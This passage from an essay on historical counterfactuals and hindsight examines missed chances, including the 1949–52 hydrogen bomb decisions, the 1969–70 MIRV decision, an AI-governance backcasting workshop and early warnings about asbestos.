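The best-known standard political scientists have developed for counterfactuals is the minimal-rewrite rule, under which an analyst changes as little of the real past as possible and then works out what follows. Levy adds that a rewrite is better when the imagined event was likely beforehand and the actual event was unlikely. A failed plot to assassinate Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 is a good counterfactual, because the plot could easily have failed and, in Levy's view, was more likely to fail than to succeed. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a poor one, because so much else would have had to be different that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy alone.

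A small rewrite of history does not guarantee a large effect. A few ballots in Florida could have made Al Gore president of the United States in 2000. Levy cites a widely praised but contested book by Frank Harvey, which concludes that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too, though many people assume otherwise. Similarly, the four-to-three vote shows that the committee could easily have refused the licence, but not whether a refusal would have protected the wells.

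Historians disagree about which alternatives to consider. Niall Ferguson accepts only those that contemporaries demonstrably considered, while Paul Schroeder also wants to examine those they failed to see. Ferguson's restriction seems better for missed decision points, at least when the aim is to judge people, because the four-part test requires somebody to have stated the option at the time. Schroeder's wider search is more useful for asking whether the harm was avoidable in principle. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that archives can contain as much evidence about options that officials discussed and dropped as about those they chose. They particularly value policies that were available, considered and narrowly defeated.

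It also matters whether the analyst imagines changing the decision or the knowledge behind it. Levy quotes Hillary Clinton, four years after voting in the Senate to authorise force in Iraq, saying that she would have voted differently "if we knew then what we know now". Her statement may well be true, but it assumes senators had different information, so it doesn't show that they could have recognised the vote as a mistake with the information they had.

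Analysts usually make one small change to history and follow its effects. For the First World War, Schroeder instead asked how much would have had to change for the war not to happen, and concluded that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult. Lebow, starting from the assassination, had concluded that the war was avoidable. An analyst of technology can use both methods. If changing a single vote seems to prevent the harm, but a list of everything needed to prevent it runs to several pages, the first result probably leaves out some obstacles.

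Capoccia and Kelemen add that the analyst has to say what a juncture was critical for. A vote that decided the future of one company may have made little difference to the use of solvents in general. Harm that accumulates slowly may have no critical juncture, only a tipping point at which a long build-up crosses a threshold. Acting in any of the years before the threshold might have helped, not just immediately before it.

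They also offer a formula for comparing rival candidates:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score rises when the juncture made the outcome much more likely, left it nearly certain, and was short compared with the period that followed.

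A decision that raised the probability of disaster from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.33 on the probability part of the formula. One that raised it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05, even though it came later. Analysts therefore have a reason not to automatically choose the last dramatic meeting before a disaster.

Capoccia and Kelemen intend the formula as an aid to thought and don't suggest that historians calculate scores. The errors it might help expose can also distort its inputs. If hindsight leads an analyst to put P₀ at 0.3 when 0.1 would be right, and P₁ stays at 0.6, the score falls by two-fifths and a real turning point looks less important. An analyst who wants a dramatic story can raise the score by setting P₀ too low.

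Comparing countries gives firmer evidence where it is possible. What did not happen in one country may have happened in another, so analysts can study a country that refused the solvent to see what refusal achieved. Capoccia's research on European democracies between the wars included both those that collapsed and those that survived their crises. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that leaving out near misses, such as the crises these democracies survived, biases the selection of cases. They add that similar cases may not be independent, because people in later ones can learn from earlier ones. For example, a government that banned a substance after seeing its neighbour's wells contaminated had information that the neighbour lacked.

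### Why plausible steps can make an improbable story

Even a careful rewrite usually needs several things to go right. Suppose two rival states are about to develop a new weapon, and an analyst says one of them could have prevented it by proposing a ban. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration, and each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Probability of the step | Probability of reaching this point |
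|---|---|---|
| One state makes the offer | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| The other accepts it | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Both keep the agreement | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| No other route leads to the weapon | 0.7 | 0.063 |

The product is about 0.06, so the story would fail about fifteen times in sixteen. Someone who reads it one step at a time may still accept all of it, because no step is absurd and two are more likely than not. Small errors in the probabilities also compound, and adding 0.1 to each one more than doubles the product, to 0.13.

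The chance that events would have taken this whole course is 0.06. But somebody who says that the state *should* have made the offer is asking what would have happened if it had, so the offer is taken as given and only the remaining steps are multiplied, which gives 0.105. Levy insists on this distinction between how plausible the imagined change is and how plausible its consequences are.

The arithmetic undermines the claim that an offer would probably have prevented the weapon, but neither figure shows that making the offer would have been pointless. If the state would have given up little by making it, and the weapon threatened millions of people, a one-in-ten chance of preventing the weapon may have been well worth taking. Staying silent could then have been a bad decision, even though an offer would probably have failed.

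The multiplication can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it covers only one route to a better result. If there had been five independent chances to prevent the weapon, each with a 0.1 probability of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. In practice the chances would rarely be independent, since the rivalry that defeated one proposal would probably weaken the next. Still, a weapon may have been fairly avoidable even if no single moment offered a good chance of avoiding it, and in that case analysts would be mistaken to look for a single missed decision point.

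### Tracing backwards from an imagined future

Planners sometimes do the same with events that have not happened. In "backcasting", people choose a desirable future and work out how the present could lead to it. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that combined this method with history. RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the Long Run Institute held the workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress.

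The organisers supplied two scenarios in which AI had helped humanity flourish by 2045. One described a decentralised society that used an AI tool for direct democracy, and the other a society where AI-enhanced and unenhanced people lived together peacefully. Two groups each took one scenario and imagined that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 explaining how it came about. They had to name the key actions of 2025 to 2030, the events that followed and the surprises along the way. Over lunch they heard about machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts around technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They then revised their accounts.

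Lempert and colleagues argue that working from a fixed future reduces the number of branches people have to consider, loosens their attachment to present conditions, and directs their attention to what they could do rather than what is most likely to happen. Hindsight bias in the strict sense cannot arise, because nobody knows the outcome. The participants also viewed the stories critically, and in the morning one group questioned the assumption that the world economy would grow twentyfold by 2045.

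In backcasting, the chosen future still plays the role that the known outcome plays in hindsight. Participants look for actions that lead to it and can easily miss the many futures in which the same actions lead somewhere worse. The group working on enhanced humans imagined patients demanding AI implants for chronic illnesses, regulators approving them, and the treatments gradually being used for more than illness. Each step is easy to picture, but the probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the ones before it. A policy that looks decisive on this path may matter little on others. Backcasting is therefore better at suggesting actions than at showing that a particular year is the last chance to take them.

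Lempert and colleagues report that after the history session, the discussions moved from challenging the scenarios towards a broader view of futures and policies. The history session may have caused this shift, but so may attempting the same task a second time, and no comparison group went without the session. The organisers recommend designing later workshops to measure the effect of the history session. They also recommend including a wider range of people and having participants develop more detailed scenarios with better data.

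The organisers' account also shows a problem with records written after the event. Its summary of the June 2024 discussion cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as evidence that useful AI may need less capital than people thought. DeepSeek became widely known for its cheap models in January 2025, before the proceedings appeared, so the reader can't tell whether a participant made the point or the organisers added it later.

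Forecasters can try a smaller version of the exercise by asking which development they would later feel they should have seen coming. They can find candidates by checking whether the parts of a forecast are consistent. A forecast in which Covid fills the hospitals while everybody keeps eating in restaurants is suspect, because frightened people change their behaviour. Likewise, a forecast of rapidly improving AI should include how voters, companies and governments will react to it. If forecasters write the candidates down with dates and probabilities, later analysts can check that record instead of relying on memory. But a forecaster who imagines many vivid scenarios may give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%, as Tetlock and Lebow's experts did with the missile crisis.

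## Two nuclear decisions that were later called missed chances

Critics later called two American weapons decisions of the Cold War missed chances. Between 1949 and 1952, the United States set out to build the hydrogen bomb and tested it. In 1969 and 1970, it chose to keep putting several independently aimed warheads on a single missile. Officials left an unusually full written record of both decisions, including forecasts that advisers made before anyone knew the outcome, so readers can check how much the critics have added in hindsight.

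### Bundy's alternative to the hydrogen bomb

President Harry Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. For the next four months, a small group of American officials and scientists argued in secret about whether to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". The bomb would get its energy from fusing light nuclei, and they expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

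McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reexamined the decision in a May 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. He believed that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed". He argued that the United States could have proposed that neither country set off a thermonuclear explosion large enough to reach the international atmosphere. Such a ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because the methods that had detected the Soviet atomic test would also have detected a thermonuclear one. Both countries could have continued their theoretical work, but neither could have been sure that it had a weapon without testing one.

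Bundy admits that this proposal "has hindsight in its details, but not in its essence". To show that the essence did not depend on hindsight, he cites a report that the General Advisory Committee (1949) wrote on 30 October 1949. The committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, was made up of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The eight members present gave an "imaginative and concerted" effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but none of them would endorse making that effort. They also observed that only an actual test could show whether a design worked.

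The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the weapon, and hoped the example would help limit war. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to "invite the nations of the world to join us in a solemn pledge". They wrote that a test by another power could very probably "be detected by available physical means", even without a system of control, and that the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if somebody broke the pledge.

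Bundy is therefore right that the mutual promise, the reliance on detecting tests and the fallback had all been written down three months before Truman decided. But his version differs from Fermi and Rabi's. They asked governments not to develop or construct the weapon, and a government could have broken that promise in its laboratories for years before anybody noticed. Bundy would have permitted the laboratory work and forbidden only the explosion, which other countries can detect. By 1982 he had seen such a treaty work for almost twenty years, since the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere.

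Bundy calls the difference between the two versions a matter of "analysis and draftsmanship" that one more discussion might have resolved. Hindsight probably affects his argument most here, because the difference looks small to someone who knows where the discussion should end. He concedes that the connections between testing, detection and Soviet secrecy "were not at all clear in 1949". Fermi and Rabi also gave most of their joint opinion to the immorality of the weapon and only one sentence to detection. Knowing about the 1963 treaty makes that sentence look like the main point, much as Fischhoff's students thought a fact more important when it fitted the ending they had read. An official in 1949 could reasonably have read the whole opinion as a moral appeal.

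### What reached Truman

Bundy writes that other choices were available and that "no one presented them to the president". The commission's own memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), shows that this is slightly too strong. The five commissioners sent it in early November under the name of their chairman, David Lilienthal. Near the end of the main text, they reported in one sentence that two advisers wanted the United States to hold back only if Soviet Russia gave the same pledge. Two pages earlier, they had told Truman that they expected to be able to detect the first Soviet test of such a bomb, but nobody connected the two statements for him.

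The commissioners split three to two against developing the bomb. The two in favour, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, recommended approaching Moscow through secret diplomatic channels before going ahead. Truman therefore received a form of "negotiate first" advice, partly from Strauss, who had been the first to call for an intensive programme. Henry Smyth, who opposed the bomb, also wanted new negotiations but rejected a conditional promise. He did not want the American position to depend on a particular Soviet act or statement, or the talks to take place under the threat of the bomb. At least one official had thus considered something close to the Fermi and Rabi condition and explained why he opposed it.

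The option reached Truman in a form he could easily pass over, and nobody argued for it afterwards. Truman gave the memorandum to his Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, but Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied the idea. Fermi and Rabi respected the secrecy rules and did not lobby, but supporters of the bomb did, including Senator Brien McMahon, who sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the case from the Joint Chiefs of Staff "made good sense". When his three official advisers brought him their recommendation on 31 January, the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and concluded that the United States had no choice.

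Bundy thinks Truman chose rightly on the question his advisers gave him, which was whether the United States should hold back alone. The physicist Herbert York had calculated that the Americans could have waited for a Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time. Bundy accepts the calculation but doubts that any president could have survived politically after holding back and then watching the Soviets apparently succeed. Bundy criticises Truman for letting others narrow the question, which Truman could have avoided without knowing the future, but does not blame him for the later arms race.

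Even if they had been asked a wider question, the advisers had reasons to keep quiet. Oppenheimer warned a colleague that autumn that any plan less binding than the existing American proposal for international control would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. Bundy also suspects that Oppenheimer's disgust with the bomb's supporters pushed him into flat opposition. On 21 October Oppenheimer called exploring the Super unavoidable, but within ten days he signed the majority's opinion.

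An official who looked up the advisers' earlier opinions would have found more reversals. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces them through the 1940s. Fermi recommended work on the bomb in 1944, opposed it in late 1945, urged it from early 1947 and opposed it again in October 1949. Oppenheimer had changed sides in much the same way. Strauss used this record against them in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, recalling that a wartime panel that included some of the committee's members had called thermonuclear reactions one of the most important subjects for study. The reversals would have made it harder for Truman to tell why this warning deserved more weight than the same people's earlier encouragement. They don't show that the advisers were wrong in 1949, and the Soviet test had given them a reason to reconsider.

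### Vannevar Bush and the first test

Bundy says of the Fermi and Rabi proposal that "it was then or never", but by his own reasoning the chance remained open after Truman's decision, because a ban on tests could still have worked at any time before the first test on 1 November 1952. In his order to Lilienthal, Truman (1950) asked the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. According to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the officials who drafted the recommendation had written that the government must consider whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" that would follow. In practice the programme did prejudge them, because a secret presidential order in March 1950 called for an all-out effort.

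In 1952 the engineer Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, tried to stop the programme before the test. Bundy describes him as the only person after Fermi and Rabi who both understood that the test would end the chance and acted vigorously to prevent that. Bush argued his case privately and reached Acheson but not Truman.

In the surviving record of one discussion, Bush is more tentative. He sat on a panel that advised the State Department on disarmament. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he suggested on 6 May that the United States could promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The United States would then learn whether the Soviets kept their word without inspecting their territory. Bush stressed that this was only an illustration,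 not a firm proposal. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, objected that an agreement without inspection would undercut the American insistence that disclosure and verification come first. The group agreed that the idea deserved careful consideration.

Bush may well have pressed harder elsewhere, and Bundy was in a good position to know. The same meeting agreed to try to recruit Bundy as executive secretary, and *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952) shows that he was sending out the panel's minutes in July. Thirty years later, he was writing partly about a cause he had known from the inside. His involvement made him better informed than most historians, but it also makes his memory of how clear the choice had been less reliable than the minutes.

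By autumn the proposal had little chance. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, acting Secretary of Defense William Foster asked for a review that year because recent progress had been so significant. A note dated 5 September at the Truman Library (1952) records that panel members were unsure whether to write a report because they feared it would leak to journalists. In the State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), officials doubted that any major new approach was feasible before the end of the year and saw no necessary connection between the coming election and the panel's work.

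Other officials thought the diplomatic opportunity would come after the test. In a draft that Commissioner Thomas Murray (1952) circulated in September, the Atomic Energy Commission called a successful explosion "a unique opportunity" to offer the Soviet Union new negotiations. Bush thought the explosion would destroy the opportunity. He looks right in hindsight, because the test did not lead to a ban on hydrogen bombs. But in September 1952 Acheson would have had to choose between two forecasts from competent people, and acting on the commission's forecast would not have delayed a programme that was succeeding.

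Barton Bernstein, Galison's co-author, wrote a separate article about this episode in 1989, titled "Crossing the Rubicon: A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?" The question mark is reasonable because the American documents can show that somebody suggested a mutual promise and that officials did not pursue it, but not how Stalin would have responded.

### Whether Stalin would have agreed

Bundy wrote before historians could use Soviet archives. He found no sign that Stalin had hesitated over the hydrogen bomb, and he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban promptly. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, later interviewed participants and visited Sarov, the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos. He told the Nuclear Museum that things opened up in the late 1980s and that Russia has since declassified much material on the programme's early years.

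Holloway's research makes Bundy's alternative look less likely to have succeeded. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising that research, reports that Stalin took little interest in the atomic bomb until the United States used it against Japan, and then told his chief physicist, "Ask for whatever you like." The effort became a crash programme, and Holloway notes that the 1946 talks on international control of atomic energy failed. According to Amok Dispatch, a book catalogue, Holloway doubts that American restraint over the hydrogen bomb would have changed Soviet policy, given Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality".

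A catalogue entry is a weak source for a historian's view, and the doubt reported there seems to be about the United States holding back alone. Fermi, Rabi and Bundy instead proposed an agreement that the Americans would abandon if they detected a Soviet test. A suspicious ruler might accept such an agreement if he thought his rival was ahead, or he might accept it while secretly preparing to break it first. Stalin's eagerness for the atomic bomb after 1945 shows that he would not willingly have stayed behind the United States, but it doesn't settle whether he would have refused to stay level with it.

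Later evidence also suggests that delay was less dangerous than people feared. Soviet physicists did not find the design that made very large hydrogen bombs practical until early 1954, more than a year after the first American test. This supports York's view that the United States could have safely waited for an answer. Stalin also died in March 1953, so if Bush had won a delay of even six months, Stalin's successors would have faced the question instead. Nobody in 1952 could have planned on that, though, so counting it in favour of Bush's judgment would credit him for luck.

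### The policy that Bundy wanted in 1982

Bundy ended his essay by arguing for a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, which he said needed "the kind of understanding now that the Fermi-Rabi idea never got in time". He also mentioned that the idea of never being the first to use nuclear weapons had received too little attention in 1950. In a footnote he referred readers to a new *Foreign Affairs* article in which he and three other former officials proposed such a policy. Both neglected ideas he found in the archives were close to ones he was promoting that spring.

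Tetlock's experts were more willing to accept that history had nearly gone another way when this suited them, and Bundy may have been too. His interest in a test ban probably helped him notice the sentence about detection. That doesn't make his reading false, because Fermi and Rabi did write the sentence in 1949. It is a stronger reason to doubt the weight he gave their idea over others in the same papers, such as the secret approach to Moscow that Dean and Strauss recommended. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he again treated the Fermi and Rabi proposal as the "neglected alternative" in his later book on nuclear decisions.

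He also claimed less than many people who identify missed chances. He declined to prescribe "a better path for history" and acknowledged that avoiding thermonuclear weapons might have had drawbacks. He objected that the government never explored the alternative. That objection holds even if Stalin would have refused, because an offer could have been worth making despite a fairly low chance of success, as the arithmetic of multi-step counterfactuals showed for a similar case.

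### Missiles with several warheads

Twenty years later the United States faced a choice about multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the programme in 1965, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and flight tests began in August 1968. The danger was that accurate MIRVs would favour whoever fired first. An attacker with single-warhead missiles must use at least one for each enemy missile it destroys, but a few missiles with several warheads each can destroy many enemy missiles in their silos. This gives each side a reason to strike early in a crisis.

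In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, the historian Stephan Kieninger (2016) uses American archives to reconstruct the decision and shows that people at the time had a good idea of when the intervention window would close. Each side could use satellites and radar to check that the other had stopped flight tests. But once a country had finished testing, only inspectors could check how many warheads its missiles carried, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its land-based missiles and planned 21 more over the following year.

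Warnings about MIRVs came early and from several sources. Carl Kaysen, a former White House official, told a Senate committee in March 1969 that failing to ban MIRVs and missile defences would bring a more dangerous arms race. In April, Senator Edward Brooke urged President Richard Nixon to propose an immediate halt to MIRV tests. In June, 45 members of Congress warned that the "nuclear genie" would be out of the bottle once testing was complete. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a Brooke resolution calling on the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons.

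Gerard Smith, who headed the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed in May 1969 that both countries "stop where we are". To support the proposal, his agency estimated that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978. At that rate, 400 such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, about three for each of the 1,054 American land-based missiles. Two staff members of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, came to support Smith's plan. Even Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, acknowledged in June that a ban was in the American interest, but he had changed his mind by September.

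Nixon refused to let Smith make the proposal. When exploratory talks with the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969, Smith did not have permission to ask what the Soviets thought about MIRVs, and the Soviet delegates did not raise the subject. In April 1970 the Americans offered a ban on testing and deployment, but not production, with on-site inspections. This would have stopped the Soviets before their first test, while the Americans, who had nearly finished testing, could have kept making the warheads. The Soviets responded with a proposed ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and required no inspections, which would have let them catch up. Kieninger concludes that the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and to be rejected by the Soviets.

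John McCloy, who chaired a committee of outside advisers on arms control, objected almost at once. His committee told Nixon in May 1970 that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. In June McCloy warned him that the policy was leading to an agreement "which almost insures a new round of arms competition". The United States completed its MIRV tests that summer. The Soviet Union began testing its own in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, earlier than the agency had forecast.

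### Kissinger's explanations and Krepon's reply

At Vladivostok, Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reached a tentative agreement that would have allowed each country 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. Kissinger was facing criticism for the agreement when he told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

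Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center research institute, rejected this account. He wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that Kissinger and the other main participants "knew full well what the consequences would be". His earlier post, Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), gives some of the evidence. On 13 July 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memo explaining that American land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets acquired MIRVs too. Krepon also quotes Kissinger's statement in his memoirs that the American offer of a ban gave the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations".

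Kieninger's documents support Krepon on the main point. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a halt to testing would limit his options. In June, when the CIA found the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme, Kissinger called them a "massive problem" because they strengthened the case for the ban he was trying to prevent. He evidently understood the argument that Soviet MIRVs would threaten the United States.

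Kissinger gave a fuller explanation in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time in 1983. He pointed out that Johnson had started the programme, and said the Nixon administration made the decision irrevocable for three reasons. First, MIRVs were the only funded new offensive programme that could counter the growing Soviet missile force, because Congress was hostile to military spending during the Vietnam War. Second, the administration doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future. Third, the Soviets "ignored our hints" that they should raise a MIRV ban in the talks.

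The archives bear out these reasons unevenly:

- The concern about Soviet numbers was real. Krepon reports that the Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Kissinger's memoirs call MIRVs "crucial" as a counterweight.
- Doubts about Soviet accuracy are believable, since Kieninger also thinks that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviets would catch up. But such doubts concern when the danger would arrive. Kissinger's memo of July 1970 shows that he expected it to arrive eventually.
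- The complaint about ignored hints is misleading. The Soviets did stay silent at Helsinki, but Nixon had forbidden his own negotiators to raise MIRVs or to explore Soviet views on them.

The 1983 explanation also fits badly with the 1974 regret. Someone who has weighed the Soviet build-up, estimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and dropped hints to Soviet negotiators has thought about the implications. He may have misjudged them, but that is different from failing to think about them.

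People can benefit from claiming not to have foreseen something, because the claim makes a choice look like an oversight. If Kissinger had failed to think hard enough in 1969, his fault was a common one and he had already partly apologised for it. If he knew the risk, accepted it and helped to draft an offer that he expected the Soviets to refuse, he owed Congress and the public an explanation of why the risk was worth taking. Roese and Vohs's account of hindsight predicts that a person in charge will tend to prefer the first version. Kissinger may still have been sincere. People misremember what they expected, and an official who had thought of the danger as distant might honestly feel four years later that he had never really considered it.

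Kissinger's critics have sometimes overstated his claim. In *Kissinger the Revisionist* (Los Angeles Times, 1987), a former office-holder recalled Kissinger implying that he had never heard what multiple-warhead missiles would lead to, and replied that the Senate had told him by an overwhelming vote. The reply is fair, but in the 1974 remark Kissinger said only that he wished he had thought more carefully, not that nobody had warned him.

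Officials can also defend themselves by making a decision look inevitable. Laird wrote in 1985 that MIRVs had been "the only feasible option" for responding to the Soviet threat, given the attitude of Congress. Yet for part of the summer of 1969 he had thought a ban was in the national interest. Laird said he had no alternative, while Kissinger said he had not thought enough about the consequences. Neither man described seeing two options and choosing between them.

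### Scoring the two cases

The table applies the four-part test, with the hydrogen bomb divided into its two decision points.

| Part of the test | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | MIRVs, 1969–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open option | Partly. Truman could have made the offer, but nobody argued for it | Barely. The test had a date and strong support | Yes, though the Pentagon would have resisted |
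| Probable effect | Doubtful | Doubtful | Uncertain, because nobody made a serious offer |
| Recorded warning | Yes, with the option stated | Yes, but tentative in the minutes | Yes, repeatedly and in detail |
| Evidence that set the moment apart | Weak | Fairly strong, because of the coming test | Strong, because of the testing schedule |

The 1949 decision scores low on the last line because Truman could have approved research in January 1950 and still made the offer a year later. The advisers had identified a natural place to stop, in the months before the first test, because nobody could be sure of the weapon without testing it. In 1969, by contrast, each flight test brought the United States closer to the point at which a ban would need inspectors, and officials had the test schedule.

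None of the three columns contains a clear yes for the probable effect, the point on which historians disagree most. For the hydrogen bomb, Holloway's research suggests that Soviet acceptance was unlikely, while Bundy thinks the attempt was worth making anyway. Galison and Bernstein decline to pursue York's reconstruction of what would have happened if the United States had given up the bomb, and focus on why the scientists kept changing their minds. Their caution is easier to defend than a confident answer either way.

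Kieninger calls the first months of Nixon's presidency a unique window for banning MIRVs but admits that nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's plan. His sources are American and include the memoirs of Smith and of Raymond Garthoff, another official who wanted a ban, so his account draws heavily on people who lost the argument. He also identifies more than one moment when a ban was possible. Garthoff believed that Johnson would have been ready to propose one in 1968 if the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia had not prevented the talks. Smith tried again after the tests of 1970, and Kieninger sees "perhaps the last chance" for a comprehensive agreement in July 1971.

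William Hyland, who worked closely with Kissinger, agreed that refusing a MIRV ban was the key decision in the first round of talks and that it damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced both a ban and a sharp limit on missile defences through the Pentagon and then persuaded Moscow to agree. Krepon thinks domestic politics was a smaller obstacle than Hyland suggests, because Nixon defied the same hawks over China and nationwide missile defence. Hyland had a motive to defend Kissinger, who was his friend, but Krepon's examples concern only opposition in Washington, not whether Moscow would have agreed.

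Krepon and Kieninger also describe the failure differently. Kieninger calls it a "mistake", partly because Nixon and Kissinger underestimated the speed of the Soviet programme. Krepon thinks they saw the risk and preferred it to going without MIRVs. Both can be right, since Nixon and Kissinger could have foreseen the danger but misjudged when it would come. But if Krepon is right about what they knew, "missed" is a poor word, because they recognised the chance to ban MIRVs in 1969 and 1970 and turned it down.

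## Early warnings about asbestos, leaded petrol, CFCs and fossil fuels

Nixon and Kissinger could tell from a schedule of missile tests when a ban would become harder to check. Officials who deal with dangerous materials seldom have such a schedule, because the harm builds up over decades and the warnings come one at a time from inspectors, doctors and chemists. The timing of these warnings has varied widely. British inspectors reported that asbestos injured workers' lungs long before anybody controlled it effectively. American scientists argued in public about leaded petrol while their government was deciding whether to allow it. But nobody is known to have warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer until companies had been selling them for more than forty years.

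Many of these dates come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of 14 case studies. For each hazard, specialists looked for the first warning and traced what people did about it.

### Asbestos

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were selling more than 100 products made from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work as one of four dusty trades under observation that year. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that she cited its "easily demonstrated danger" to workers and cases of lung injury that doctors had attributed to it. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles. Her findings appeared in an annual report widely read by politicians and policymakers.

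In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry into industrial diseases about a patient who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people who had been in the carding room when he started. Murray said he had only the man's word for this. He believed the disease was now less likely because factories took more trouble over dust. The inquiry did not add asbestos to its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked the nine deaths. The same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and described equipment to capture the dust at its source.

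A reasonable official in 1906 could have concluded that asbestos dust injured lungs and that ventilation would help, but could not have known how many people it was killing. Deane wrote that reliable mortality statistics for a single factory were "practically unattainable" in the time inspectors had. Asbestos was also only one of the four dusty trades she covered, and historians quoted by Prospect observe that industrial society treated such deaths as an inevitable by-product. Gee and Greenberg argue that the authorities could at least have begun long-term surveys of workers' health and exposure to dust. Their criticism is fair, because surveys were needed when nobody knew how large the problem was.

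Factory Department inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence of harm from asbestos to justify further action, yet by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, reported the first health study of asbestos workers. Of the 363 they examined, about a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The disease affected 66% of those with twenty or more years in the job and none of those with less than four. The true figures were probably higher, because the inspectors examined only people still well enough to work.

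It is hard to argue that officials failed to recognise the danger of asbestos after 1930. The government issued dust regulations in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, not the people who installed or removed asbestos. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the regulations before 1968.

The case is less simple for cancer, which causes most of the deaths people now associate with asbestos. Doctors reported lung cancer in asbestos workers from the 1930s, and in 1955 Richard Doll found about ten times the normal risk among men with at least twenty years' exposure. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after finding that 45 of 47 patients had been exposed. The European Environment Agency classes mesothelioma before 1959 as "ignorance", meaning that people did not know the harm existed.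 An analyst who puts Deane's report beside the 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers that the agency expected in western Europe over 35 years credits her with more foresight than she had. But controlling the dust to prevent the disease she did report would also have prevented many of the cancers.

Officials repeatedly had reason to feel reassured because asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear, and factories usually became less dusty in the meantime. Each generation could therefore say, as Murray had, that the sick had worked in conditions that no longer existed. At a conference in 1964, researchers who had studied the regulated part of one British factory still thought the danger to life there might have disappeared. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in knowledge the "latency lacuna".

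Officials also had benefits to consider. Works in Progress' *The asbestos times* links demand for asbestos to the danger of fire in fast-growing cities. One writer claimed in 1919 that asbestos could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s. As late as 1967, *The Lancet*, a medical journal, called it "ludicrous" to ban such a valuable material in all circumstances. But some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s, and substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s.

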